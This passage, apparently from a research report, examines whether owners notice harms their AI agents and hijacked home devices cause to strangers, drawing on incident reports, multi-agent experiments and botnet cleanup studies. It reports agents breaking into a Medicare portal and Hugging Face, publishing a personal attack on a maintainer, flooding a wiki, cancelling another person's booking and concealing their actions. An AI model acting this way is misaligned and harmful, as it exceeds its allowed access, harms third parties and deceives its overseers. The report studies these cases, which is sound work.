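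The owner had taken more care to protect themselves than to protect other people. They ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts so that it could not leak their personal data. The main protection for others was an instruction not to be "an asshole", in a file that also called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it not to back down. This is only weak evidence that the owner cared less about others, because leaked data is a familiar danger and a vindictive blog post by a coding agent was a new one.

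The owner was also hard to find because they switched between AI models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. This adds to the problem Chocron and colleagues described, that nobody can match the behaviour to the owner.

The owner's account may be untrue. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack on its own, a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. He favours the first explanation partly because the agent's activity record shows it working day and night for 59 hours and publishing the attack eight hours in. If the owner directed the attack, they knew about it from the start, and the case is not evidence of whether owners notice harm.

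Shambaugh was soon harmed by AI a second time, when the news site Ars Technica covered the affair in an article containing quotations that AI had made up and attributed to him. Within about a week of the original attack, the site had retracted the article and admitted the error, and the reporter had apologised publicly. Shambaugh still wanted the site to explain more precisely what it was retracting. But Ars Technica has a public reputation, and its statement drew more than 1,300 comments, whereas MJ Rathbun's owner had no public name to protect, so little of the harm came back to them (low ρ).

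### When the owner is a company

Companies might be expected to notice more than hobbyists do, because they have security staff, stored records and reputations to protect. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was the owner in several of the 2026 cases, because it set the agents' tasks and stood to benefit from their work.

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. It lacked the safeguards that OpenAI's public models usually have. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

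After a review of billions of past agent runs, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. The company told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 29 days later. It emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff found the message almost 36 hours later. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email.

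The harm was modest. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the information "not particularly sensitive". *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), from the American network ABC News, reports that the government closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems. The closure may have inconvenienced researchers who used the portal and had no connection with the agent. The ABC News report dates the breach to 18 July, but the tabled documents and Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) put it in June.

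Services Australia has a round-the-clock security centre, but the government learned of the break-in only from OpenAI. If the company had not gone back through its records, perhaps nobody would have known. Even after OpenAI told them about the break-in, officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until the company briefed them on 22 September.

Individuals would not necessarily take even longer than OpenAI did, because OpenAI had billions of runs to search and an individual may have only one agent's log. The harder part for an individual is having a reason to open an old log.

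That July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. An OpenAI security engineer said in a talk that staff did not realise what had happened until Hugging Face announced that unknown AI models had hacked it (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who put the delay at about a week, by which time the attack was over and the FBI knew about it.

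In a statement carried in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said that it had started working with Hugging Face immediately and gone public the next day, and that it was still notifying others whom its models had affected less seriously. Hugging Face had noticed the harm and spoken up, and its case may well have prompted the review that turned up the Medicare breach, which the victim had not noticed. The sources do not establish that link, however.

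Other harms besides the Medicare one also came to light late. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had taken months to discover or disclose two more incidents, both of which it rated "critical".

An owner can also notice and keep quiet. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes roughly 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents left on a German software developers' wiki. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, so there was hardly anyone to object. Outside researchers published the story in September, and the next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. It said it had considered the episode similar to misbehaviour it had already made public, which implies that it knew about the posts.

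The table compares the four cases with the clearest timelines.

| | Gym waiting list | MJ Rathbun | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bore the cost | Another gym member | A volunteer maintainer | The Australian government | Hugging Face |
| Who noticed first | The owner | The victim | The owner | The victim |
| What told the owner | The agent | The agent, passing on complaints | A review of past runs | The victim's announcement |
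| How long the owner took to learn | Apparently the same evening | Less than a week | Up to 54 days | About a week |
| What happened next | Place not restored, flaw reported | Apologies, agent inactive after about a week | Portal closed, data moved | Joint investigation |

Both victims who noticed first had unusual expertise. Hugging Face is a technology company, and Shambaugh knew how agents like MJ Rathbun worked. The gym member may have seen that the booking was gone, but would probably have blamed a glitch. Victims without such expertise may therefore do little to alert owners, although four cases are far too few to be sure.

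### The harms that never become cases

An incident database includes a harm only if somebody notices it, connects it with an AI system and makes it public. The share of harms that owners detect can't be calculated from such a database, because the total number of harms is unknown. Suppose agents harm strangers 10,000 times in a year, owners detect ten of those harms, and only those ten become public. The detection rate is 0.1%, but the database would look the same if agents had caused only ten harms, owners had detected all of them, and all ten had become public, which would be a detection rate of 100%.

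The gym case shows how much incident records depend on publicity. OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor run by an international organisation of mostly rich countries, is dated 10 August, the day the Australian Broadcasting Corporation published the story. The incident had happened about four months earlier, and Andrew had known about it all along. If he had never told anyone, the stranger's lost place would probably not have been recorded in any database.

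Much of the record of the MJ Rathbun case also comes from its victim, Shambaugh. One report in the public AI Incident Database, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), is a copy of Shambaugh's own post. Another agent came to public attention because it misrepresented a journalist who could write about it in a national newspaper. In The Guardian's *An AI bot invited me to its party in Manchester*, the journalist recounts that the agent was organising a party and falsely told dozens of potential sponsors that the journalist had agreed to cover it.

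Databases can also give the wrong impression of who notices harm. A victim often has reason to speak up, while an owner who discovers that her agent has hurt someone may prefer to fix it quietly or do nothing. As an invented example, suppose that owners notice 200 harms and make one in a hundred public, while victims notice 40 and make one in four public. The database will then contain two cases that owners noticed and ten that victims noticed. Victims will appear to notice five times as often as owners, when in fact owners notice five times as often as victims. A shortage of public cases like Andrew's is therefore poor evidence that owners rarely notice.

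Other distortions make owners seem to notice harm more often than they do. Dramatic harms such as break-ins and personal attacks are easy to notice and make good stories, so they probably make up more of the record than slow websites do. An owner is also more likely to hear about a harm that makes the news. If the harms in databases are unusually conspicuous, owners will have missed a larger share of the harms that were never recorded.

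*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. It is useful for studying disobedient agents, but its definition of an incident excludes harm that serves the owner. For example, it would not include an agent that crashed a shop's website to get the ninety-second price for an owner who was happy with the result. In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both overstepped its task and did something deceptive, such as concealing its actions. Agents that concealed their actions successfully are missing from the catalogue, so owners cannot safely assume that an agent will confess as Andrew's did.

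Harm to owners probably reaches incident databases more easily than harm to strangers. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records that multiple developers reported losing files and databases to the same AI model. Each developer knew what they had lost and which agent had been working on it. If thirty different shopping agents each caused a slow Saturday at a different small shop, none of the shopkeepers would have such a clear loss to report or know that an agent was involved. So even a careful count of recorded harms would not show whether agents harm owners or strangers more often.

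Safety testers know how many times they ran an agent, so they can estimate how often it misbehaves under test conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, logged 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs, according to The Next Web. These figures don't show whether an ordinary owner would have noticed the actions.

To estimate how often owners notice harm to others, researchers would have to start from what agents did, not from complaints. With owners' consent, they could draw a random sample of real runs and have reviewers search the action logs for harm to third parties. Before showing each owner the findings, they could ask what she already knew. OpenAI searched its past runs in a similar way, but it was looking for misbehaviour by its own agents, not measuring what owners notice. Even a well-run study would miss harms that leave no trace in the logs, such as customers lost by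 a website that an agent slowed down.

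## Can an owner see costs that are spread thinly over many people?

Even a reviewer who read every line of an owner's action log would miss some harms. Suppose 10,000 owners each have a shopping agent that costs the same website two cents a day in server time. The site's operator pays $200 a day, or $73,000 a year. Each owner's agent accounts for $7.30 of that yearly total, and its log shows only ordinary page requests.

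An owner who valued a stranger's dollar as much as her own would still have no reason to check for this kind of harm. In the coffee-grinder example, a check took $2 of the owner's time and raised the chance of detection by 0.1, and an owner with more conscience would have made it. Here, the same check on a whole year's harm would be worth only 0.1 × $7.30, or 73 cents. Skipping it is also better overall, since 10,000 such checks would cost $20,000 and prevent $7,300 of harm. But if the company that makes the agent could halve the agent's page requests with $5,000 of engineering time, it would save the operator $36,500 a year.

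Damage that happens all at once, when a limit is passed, is even harder to blame on anyone. If the site fails above a million requests a day, 10,000 agents making 110 each will bring it down. Any one owner could truthfully say the site would have failed even without her agent. About 910 agents would have to stop before the site recovered.

### Shared roads and servers

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents choose each day between two identical roads. A road took 20 minutes when empty and 100 when everyone used it, so an even split gave everyone 60 minutes. All the agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. When a daily tip named the road that had been quieter the day before, the average journey took 64 minutes.

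The researchers then added one sentence warning that many drivers would probably see the same tip and switch, so the quieter road might fill up. About 96% of the agents now crowded onto one road. The average journey rose to 95 minutes and had not improved after 100 rounds.

An owner reading her agent's log would have seen the agent's route and travel time for each of the past five days, the tip, the warning, and usually a sensible-sounding reason for staying on the same road, such as that other drivers were about to switch. She would not have seen how fast the other road was. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, she would have saved 69 minutes if only her agent had switched. The other drivers would also have saved 69 minutes in total, but each of the 46 still on the crowded road would have saved only 1.6 minutes, too little for any of them to notice.

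The size of the effect depended heavily on the model. With two models from other companies, the warning added only about three and five minutes. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before answering cut the average under the warning to between 70 and 75 minutes, but agents running on a newer OpenAI model with default settings crowded onto one road even without the warning. Every prompt also told the agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to overthink.

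People did much better. Six groups of 20 paid participants got the same tip and warning and averaged 62 minutes, apparently because some habitually followed the tip and others avoided it. In mixed groups of 15 agents and five people, the people drifted to the empty road and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. Most of the delay would therefore have fallen on the agents' owners, who would still have struggled to see what was wrong.

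A second experiment shows the same thing with computing. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each agent one job to run on either of two servers. In the main test, nine jobs remained in the last round. The larger server, which had just recovered from a failure, could take six jobs and the smaller one two. When the agents saw a record proving that the larger server worked again, four of the five models sent almost every request there, so about six jobs finished and the smaller server sat idle. The fifth model favoured the smaller server and finished fewer than five jobs.

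Each of those nine logs would show that the agent read the evidence correctly and asked for a working server. Three would also show that the server was full. An owner whose job failed would probably blame bad luck. Only someone who can see all nine requests and both servers can notice the waste.

### An agent each, or one for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) offers evidence on whether it helps to let agents talk to each other. It compared teams in which each user had their own agent with a single agent that served everyone, using 77 scenarios in four simulated settings. The agents in these teams could exchange messages. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings.

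| What the users shared | Measure | One agent for everyone | An agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | Share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for merging code before a release | Share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

The fourth setting was a group food order or booking in which one user had a particular request, such as only a side dish. Across the models, a single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did.

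In the computing budget case, an owner would have woken up to unfinished jobs and blamed the budget, which was too small for everybody. She would not have known that the group could have done twice as much by ordering the work better. In larger groups, many agents never did anything. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen.

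With the group order, the special request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases the agent ordered before reading it. That agent's owner would have seen dinner arrive and found no objection from anyone in the log up to that point.

Some of the harm would be easy to see in a log. With the computing budget, agents built on some models cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run. But the runs in which this happened usually produced more value for the group, so an owner who stopped her agent from doing it might have reduced the total.

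The comparison slightly favors the single agent, because it received every user's request in one place. On the open internet, strangers' agents don't receive each other's users' requests and often can't message each other. When Paliskara and colleagues stopped the agents from messaging each other, the Opus 5 teams sharing a computing budget fell from 30% of the best achievable value to 7%. At the clinic, though, removing messages slightly hurt only one of the five models and even helped Opus 5, perhaps because the agents there could still read shared patient notes.

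### The people who read the contributions

Outside the laboratory, some of the best measurements come from open-source software, where much of the work happens in public. Outsiders propose changes through pull requests, which a maintainer has to read and accept or close. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites a report by GitHub, the main host for such projects, that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. MJ Rathbun's pull request made the news because of the attack that followed, but most bad pull requests only take up a maintainer's time.

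*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", or low-value AI-generated work. It found 1,786, nearly all from autumn 2025 or later. These came from 1,074 accounts, and the typical account had sent one. Hugging Face's Transformers library received 454 from 298 accounts, and Click, a Python toolkit, received 291 from 256 accounts.

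Maintainers accepted only 11 of the 1,786 requests. They typically closed the rest within about six and a half hours, and they gave no reason more often than they gave any particular reason. So an owner whose agent sent one of these would have seen a single tidy contribution closed the same day, perhaps without explanation. She would have had to browse the project's closed requests to learn that hundreds of other people had done the same. The count leaves out projects that don't label slop, and it may include some clumsy work by human beginners. It also mixes agents working alone with people who used AI and sent the result themselves.

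*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 294 widely used projects together received about 520 more pull requests a week in 2025 than expected from earlier years. That averages fewer than two extra per project per week, though some projects got far more. The acceptance rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than expected. The study had no comparison group without AI, so other changes in 2025 could explain part of this.

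In their results, about 497 of the 520 extra requests came from people who had contributed to the same project more than once, rather than from strangers. Maintainers can talk to regular contributors, who also have reputations to lose, so these owners may be easier to reach than the typical sender of slop.

Many contributions can do harm in total even when most of them are good. curl is a free tool for transferring data over the internet, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, says it has perhaps thirty billion installations. Junk reports of security flaws, many of them AI-written, overwhelmed the project in 2025, and it stopped paying rewards for reports in February 2026, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post on Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se. From March the reports became much better but also more frequent, and by May the project was getting more than one a day, double the 2025 rate.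 In another post, *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg wrote that he spent almost all his days on them and that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. He reported in *Daniel's week* (April 2026) that more than twenty other projects had told him in an informal poll that they were seeing the same trend.

An owner whose agent found one of these flaws would see a detailed report and perhaps a public credit. She would be right to think she had helped, because the curl project fixes the bugs. Most reports come from people who have never contacted the project before, according to daniel.haxx.se, so few of them know what it is like to read the hundredth report of the season.

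curl refused all security reports for the whole of July 2026. daniel.haxx.se's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes immediate relief among the maintainers, and several other projects followed with breaks of their own. Stenberg did not yet know whether attackers had gained from the pause, but he would be surprised if they had. Since late October, curl has asked people to file the less serious reports in public, in the hope that more volunteers will help with them.

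Other projects have written rules. Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, as cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). Most of these policies allowed AI help, and about three quarters required a human to be involved. GitHub also now lets maintainers limit pull requests from outsiders or turn them off. In the survey by Afroz and colleagues, 71% of 229 practitioners said they would probably close submissions with obvious warning signs without reviewing them.

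These defences save time, but most of them do little to inform owners. If an automatic filter rejects an agent's work, the owner learns only that one project turned it down. Requiring a human to take part should inform owners more, because they at least have to spend some of their own time on each submission.

The evidence on websites is weaker. The surveyed museums and libraries mostly blamed training crawlers, and Cheq's figure for shopping agents counts visits, not what they cost the sites. The estimate of two cents a day could be far too high or far too low.

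### Sharing that needs nobody to notice

Small changes can reduce thinly spread harm. In the server experiment, the researchers gave each agent a different random number without saying what to do with it. Completed jobs rose from 6.00 to 7.25 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and from 5.04 to 7.25 with a Gemini model, but with two other models, nearly all the agents still made the same choice. Giving all nine agents the same number did not produce the improvement, so the benefit came from the agents having different information. In the road experiment, the average journey took 95 minutes when all 20 agents got the warning, and 65 minutes when only five got it and the rest saw both roads' travel times.

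Rules helped in *Worse Together* too. Clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 clinic teams from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. Paliskara and colleagues also reran group orders in which a team had ignored the special request. When the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of reruns, compared with 46% without the block. Neither change depended on an owner noticing anything, but each needed someone in charge of the clinic's procedures or the ordering software.

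It is less clear whether agents can share things better than people do. Only the road game included people, and they came within two minutes of the best possible average, so agents could have done only slightly better. A clinic with fifty callers and a full calendar might be a fairer test, but that experiment included no human receptionists.

curl has tried something like a single shared agent. In autumn 2026 it joined a free Anthropic service that scans open-source code for flaws, which could replace many strangers' agents searching for the same ones. The first batch contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Maintainers confirmed five, all minor, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, as daniel.haxx.se recounts. Stenberg thought the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial. But Anthropic had used the same scanner in September to find one of curl's worst flaws in a long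 time.

A price could also address these costs without the owner ever knowing that the site had a problem. If the website charged each agent two cents a day, the operator would break even, and an owner-aligned agent would have a reason to reload pages less often, because it would be spending its owner's money. The effect would depend on what the site charged for. Faivre and Cen observe that a tax on data centres' electricity use would encourage them to use less, while a tax on the capacity they reserve would encourage steadier use. By the same logic, a flat daily fee would not discourage ten thousand agents from arriving at nine in the morning, but a higher charge at busy times might.

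Charging a fee works less well for volunteers, since a fee for reporting bugs would also put off the people who find serious ones. curl did stop paying for reports. The total number of reports still rose, but junk reports had nearly disappeared by spring. AI models were improving over the same months, so ending the payments may not be why the junk declined.

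## Do owners of hijacked home devices notice and clean them up?

In most of the agent cases so far, nobody told the owner about the harm while it was happening. Criminals hijack cameras, routers and other home devices to attack strangers, and researchers working with internet providers have tested what the owners do when somebody tells them and what happens when nobody does.

### What the owner can see

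Mirai, a family of malware (malicious software) that spreads by itself, came to prominence in 2016. *The Thing Doesn't Have a Name* (Bouwmeester, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. The malware scans the internet for devices and tries a list of standard usernames and passwords on each one. When a login works, it sends the device's address and password to the attacker, whose server installs the malware. The device then joins a botnet, a network of hijacked devices that an attacker controls remotely, usually to attack or defraud others. The attacker can order the whole botnet to flood a website with traffic until it fails. Later in 2016, an attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, made Twitter, Netflix and Reddit unreachable for many people. Dyn estimated that up to 100,000 infected devices took part.

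The owners of those devices had little reason to suspect anything. McDermott, Isaacs and Petrovski (2019), in *Evaluating Awareness and Perception of Botnet Activity*, infected internet-connected cameras with Mirai in a closed network and recorded the video from one while it attacked another computer. The video stayed as responsive as before. They showed 158 people this recording and one from an uninfected camera, and asked when each camera had been attacking. About the same share could not tell for the attacking camera (59%) as for the uninfected one (61%).

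Those who answered seem to have guessed. In the recording with the attack, 22% picked the first ten seconds, when nothing was happening, while 18% and 19% picked the two ten-second stretches during the attack. None of the 23 self-described novices and only one of the eight experts identified the attack.

Seeing the camera's network traffic helped people spot one kind of attack, which covered the screen in red and black lines. One novice explained that "program code went red". With another kind, which looked different on the screen, the stretches of traffic that contained the attack got hardly more votes than those that didn't. An agent's action log may have the same limitation, since it doesn't mark page requests to a small shop in red when the shop's server starts to fail.

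In the survey, 84% of respondents said they would be concerned or very concerned about a device that was infected but still worked, although more respondents ranked cost as a device's most important feature than ranked security first.

Worried owners can check for infections on a free website that researchers in Japan launched in February 2022. *Am I Infected?* (Sasaki, Inazawa and colleagues, 2025) describes the site, which checks whether the visitor's internet address has recently contacted decoy devices or unused addresses, as a device scanning for victims would. Over 27 months, 114,747 people used it, and 171 of them received a warning that something on their connection was infected. Use jumped after television and newspaper coverage, so publicity probably prompted more checks than symptoms did.

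The site found about one infection for every 670 people who checked. The check takes only a few minutes, but an owner who considered those odds might reasonably not bother, especially if an infection would mostly hurt somebody else. The site can also miss malware that is not actively spreading, so a device can be infected despite a clean result.

Of the 171 people with infections, 67 came back for a second check at least a day later, and 59 of those were clean. The outcome for the other 104 is unknown, so the share who got rid of the infection could be anywhere from 35% to 95%. Sasaki and colleagues also surveyed some of the users whose cleanup they could not confirm. Seven of the 13 with malware had not tried to fix it, but only one of the seven saw no need to. Most of the others did not know how, found it too difficult or could not easily afford a replacement.

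### The walled garden experiment

The victim of a Mirai attack can see the address of the attacking device but not who owns it. The owner's internet provider can match the two, so it can send the owner the message that the shopkeeper in the grinder story could not. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues found in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* that about 88% of Mirai-infected addresses belonged to consumer broadband providers. They worked with one such provider in Europe to test two ways of telling customers that their devices were infected.

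The provider already ran a walled garden, a quarantine that blocks most of a customer's traffic until the customer deals with an infection. Quarantined customers could reach only 41 approved sites, including webmail and online banking. If they tried to open any other page, they saw a notice that said "You probably have not noticed anything yet" and explained how to remove the malware. The provider also emailed them the same text. To get out, customers filled in a form describing what they had done. The provider released them immediately, without checking, unless it kept finding them infected.

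From November 2017 to April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 123 customers with Mirai infections to three groups. They put 40 in the walled garden, sent 40 only the email, and left 43 as a control group that heard nothing for 14 days. The study also included 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier with an older, more technical notice, for a total of 220. For comparison, the researchers followed infections among the provider's business customers and customers of its cheaper brand, who received no such notices. They counted a customer as clean if the infection disappeared from the monitoring data within 14 days and did not reappear in the next 21.

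| Group | Customers | Clean within 14 days | Median length of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walled garden, new notice | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Walled garden, old notice | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice (control) | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| No notice, cheaper brand | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| No notice, business customers | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Quarantine worked well. If 74% of the infections would have disappeared anyway, it removed about 70% of the rest. Email had no measurable benefit.

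Interviews with 76 customers suggest that the email mostly failed because people did not notice it (low n). Only 8 of the 16 customers in the email group remembered getting the message and 6 remembered reading it, whereas 54 of the 60 quarantined customers remembered reading theirs. Some people suspected a scam, but 56 of the 60 who had read a notice in either form said they had done something about it, so their willingness to act once they knew (c) was high.

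The experiment may have been too small to detect a benefit from emails. If six in sixteen people read them and nearly all of those fixed the problem, the share of customers with clean devices would rise from 74% to about 83%, which a comparison between 40 customers and 43 could easily miss.

Customers had more trouble finding the infected device than noticing that something was wrong. The provider could tell them that a device in their home was infected, but not which one. About a third of the quarantined customers ran a virus scanner on their computer, which does nothing for an infected camera. Those customers took longer to get rid of the infection, but about 90% had done so within two weeks, the same as everyone else. Many of them had also unplugged a suspicious device, which works even if the owner misunderstands the problem. About 40% of quarantined customers mentioned disconnecting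 a device, compared with 7.5% of the email group.

Quarantine also gave owners a reason of their own to act, because it cut off their internet. In the formula for when a check is worth making, the harm to the owner (h) rose from almost zero with the infection alone to enough that most people would spend an evening fixing the problem. We therefore can't infer from the 92% how many would have acted for the sake of strangers.

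Of the 137 quarantined customers, 22 complained that they could not work and six threatened to cancel their contracts. Çetin and colleagues note that few providers run walled gardens, because providers bear the cost and risk losing customers.

### Why infections disappear when nobody has noticed them

Among customers who got no notice, 58% to 74% of infections vanished within two weeks. Infections can vanish without the owner noticing them, because Mirai normally sits in a device's temporary memory, which a restart wipes. Someone who unplugs a camera to move it removes the malware without knowing it was there. In the control group, 37% of infections showed up only once or twice and were gone within an hour. Business customers' infections lasted longest, probably because these customers leave more of their devices running all the time.

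Restarting can't be the whole explanation, because it leaves the weak password in place. Çetin and colleagues infected seven devices in a laboratory and restarted them. This removed the malware from all seven, but six caught it again after they were reconnected to the internet, on average within an hour and, for the router, in less than two minutes. The researchers have no satisfactory explanation for why most of the devices in people's homes nevertheless stayed clean for at least three weeks, or why only 5 of the 97 customers quarantined with the old notice showed another infection in the following five months.

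*User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* (Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues, 2021) reports a later trial with 177 infected customers of a Dutch provider and its cheaper brand. The researchers interviewed 95 of them by phone, two weeks after the notice or, for the control group, which got no notice, two weeks after the infection was detected. Of the 45 control-group customers interviewed, 33 had taken none of the steps that the provider recommends. But 23 of the 45 no longer had the infection, so at least 11 had got rid of it without taking any of those steps.

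The other 12 had at least identified a device, and eight of them had updated its software. If all 12 had identified the device because they noticed signs of the infection, 27% of owners would have detected it. The real figure is probably much lower, because some had only seen that a security update was available, and an owner can't learn from an update that the device has been attacking strangers. The sample is small, but it is the closest these experiments come to directly measuring how often owners notice unprompted.

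Mirai mainly harms third parties, not the owners of infected devices, so the owners did not notice the infections. This was also partly why the researchers considered it acceptable to leave the control group uninformed for two weeks.

### Following the instructions

The provider in that trial asked customers to take five steps: identify the devices that might be infected, change the passwords on those devices, restart them, reset the router, and change the router's password. Of the 50 notified customers whom Rodríguez and colleagues interviewed, 46 took at least one of these steps but only 12 took all five. The infection was gone for 43 of the 50 (86%), compared with 51% of the control group.

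Following more of the instructions seemed to help. In the researchers' statistical model, taking all five steps raised the chance of clearing the infection by 32%, though this estimate is rough because it is based on only 95 people. Signs of other malware on the same connection cut the chance by 54%. Getting the notice made more difference than following it closely, perhaps because many people found their own solution, such as disconnecting the device. The number of steps people took was not clearly related to whether they said they had understood the notice.

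Email worked better than in the earlier experiment. Nine of the 11 people interviewed from the email group had read the message, and eight had clean devices. But a mail server fault had cut that group to 16 customers, so this is weak evidence against the earlier result.

People's reasons for acting were mostly selfish. Of the 37 quarantined customers who remembered the notice, 19 said they wanted their internet back, and another nine said they wanted that and also thought a safe internet was important. Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that only 11 of the 50 notified customers (22%) had a social motive. That count may be too low because it appears to leave out the nine with mixed reasons, or too high because some people who want "a safe internet" may mainly want to protect themselves from problems such as bank fraud.

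An earlier study of 1,208 quarantined customers, *Let Me Out!* (Çetin, Altena and colleagues, 2018), suggests that most of those who released themselves from quarantine removed the infection first, even though they could have submitted the form without fixing anything. About two thirds of customers released themselves, and 71% of those had got rid of the infection during their first quarantine. Of those who were quarantined again, 48% were clean after the second quarantine. The study mostly concerned malware on computers and had no control group, so some of these infections might have gone anyway, for example because an antivirus program removed them in the background.

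Bouwmeester and colleagues listened by phone as owners tried to clean up their devices. In 2020 a Dutch provider emailed its infected customers, and a researcher called them the next day. Seventeen agreed to talk through the same five steps as they tried to follow them. None had started before the call, although they may have been waiting for it.

People often had to guess which device was infected, and one man listed 22 connected devices. Most worked by elimination. Eight suspected a device that had recently given them trouble, which is a poor clue if an infected camera works as well as a clean one. Thirteen settled on a device and three blamed the router. Only three people managed to change the suspect device's password. Four thought it had no password, and four did not know how to change it, including a man whose camera had been installed by a friend who had since died. Nine people switched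 the router off and on instead of fully resetting it as instructed.

Only four of the 17 owners completed every step, but 14 had clean devices over the next four days. Three of those 14 had devices that were infected again within two weeks. None of the 17 could tell whether they had succeeded, because no device reported that the malware was gone. An owner who wants to correct a harm may therefore stop too early or keep going after the problem is fixed.

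One participant did not see why he should bother, since he had no problems with his devices. When the researcher explained that criminals were using infected devices against other people, he said he was "happy to cooperate". That is encouraging, but the researcher was on the phone waiting for him to start, and people who get an email may be less willing.

### Malware that survives a restart

If many infections vanished because devices were restarted, malware that survives a restart should last much longer. *Difficult for Thee, But Not for Me* (Rodríguez, Fukkink and colleagues, 2022) compared 760 customers of a Dutch provider who had one of three kinds of malware. One of these, QSnatch, infects storage devices made by QNAP, hides among the system files and blocks updates.

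| Malware | Customers | Average infection | Median infection | Still infected after 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai | 107 | 19 days | 1 day | None |
| Windows malware | 425 | 36 days | Less than a day | About 10% |
| QSnatch | 228 | 108 days | 76 days | About 30% |

QSnatch also harms the owner, because it steals passwords and files. Even so, half the infections lasted more than ten weeks. Most of the 57 owners the researchers interviewed described themselves as technically skilled, and a majority worked in IT.

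The difficulty of the repair explains some of the delay. QNAP's advice listed 84 separate actions, which the provider condensed into nine steps. But most of the people interviewed did not find the steps especially hard, and 35 of the 57 said they needed an hour or less.

The timing suggests that many owners did not know their devices were infected. A change of computer systems had delayed some of the provider's notices, and the owners interviewed removed QSnatch immediately or soon after a notice arrived, though some needed more than one. So the main failure seems to have been that no signal reached owners (low s), though some also missed the first notice or put off acting on it. The comparison is imperfect because people who buy storage devices differ from people who buy cameras, but it is still a reason not to judge owners' vigilance by how quickly Mirai disappears.

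### The botnets of 2025 and 2026

Besides flooding websites, hijacked devices now serve in residential proxy networks, which send customers' traffic through household internet connections. A fraudster abroad can then appear to be an ordinary family at home. The operators of BADBOX 2.0, a botnet made up largely of cheap Android TV boxes, sold this kind of access and also used the devices for advertising fraud. HUMAN Security, a security company, reported in March 2025 that the botnet had infected more than a million devices, and in a lawsuit that July Google put the number above ten million. Some of the boxes came with the malware already installed, so their owners never saw them work without it.

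Aisuru, a botnet descended from Mirai, was used mainly for attacks. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, estimated in late 2025 that Aisuru controlled one to four million devices. Cloudflare also recorded an Aisuru attack of 29.7 terabits per second, nearly fifty times the size of the September 2016 Mirai attack that McDermott and colleagues describe as unprecedented. A related botnet, Kimwolf, had taken over more than two million devices by January 2026, according to Synthient, a company that tracks proxy networks. Kimwolf spread by using residential proxy networks to reach other devices in the same homes. Google disrupted one of those networks, IPIDEA, that month and removed millions of devices from it.

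Security companies did most of the work of exposing these networks, but an owner helped to expose an earlier generation of infected TV boxes. In January 2023 Daniel Milisic, a Canadian security consultant, reported that a box he had bought online was contacting addresses linked to malware. He found out because he was running software that filters and lists a device's connections, which few people who buy a cheap TV box do.

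In June 2025 the FBI published warning signs to help owners spot BADBOX 2.0. Most of them concern the product itself, such as an unfamiliar brand or a promise of free streaming. The list also includes unexplained internet traffic, but an owner would need some way to see that traffic.

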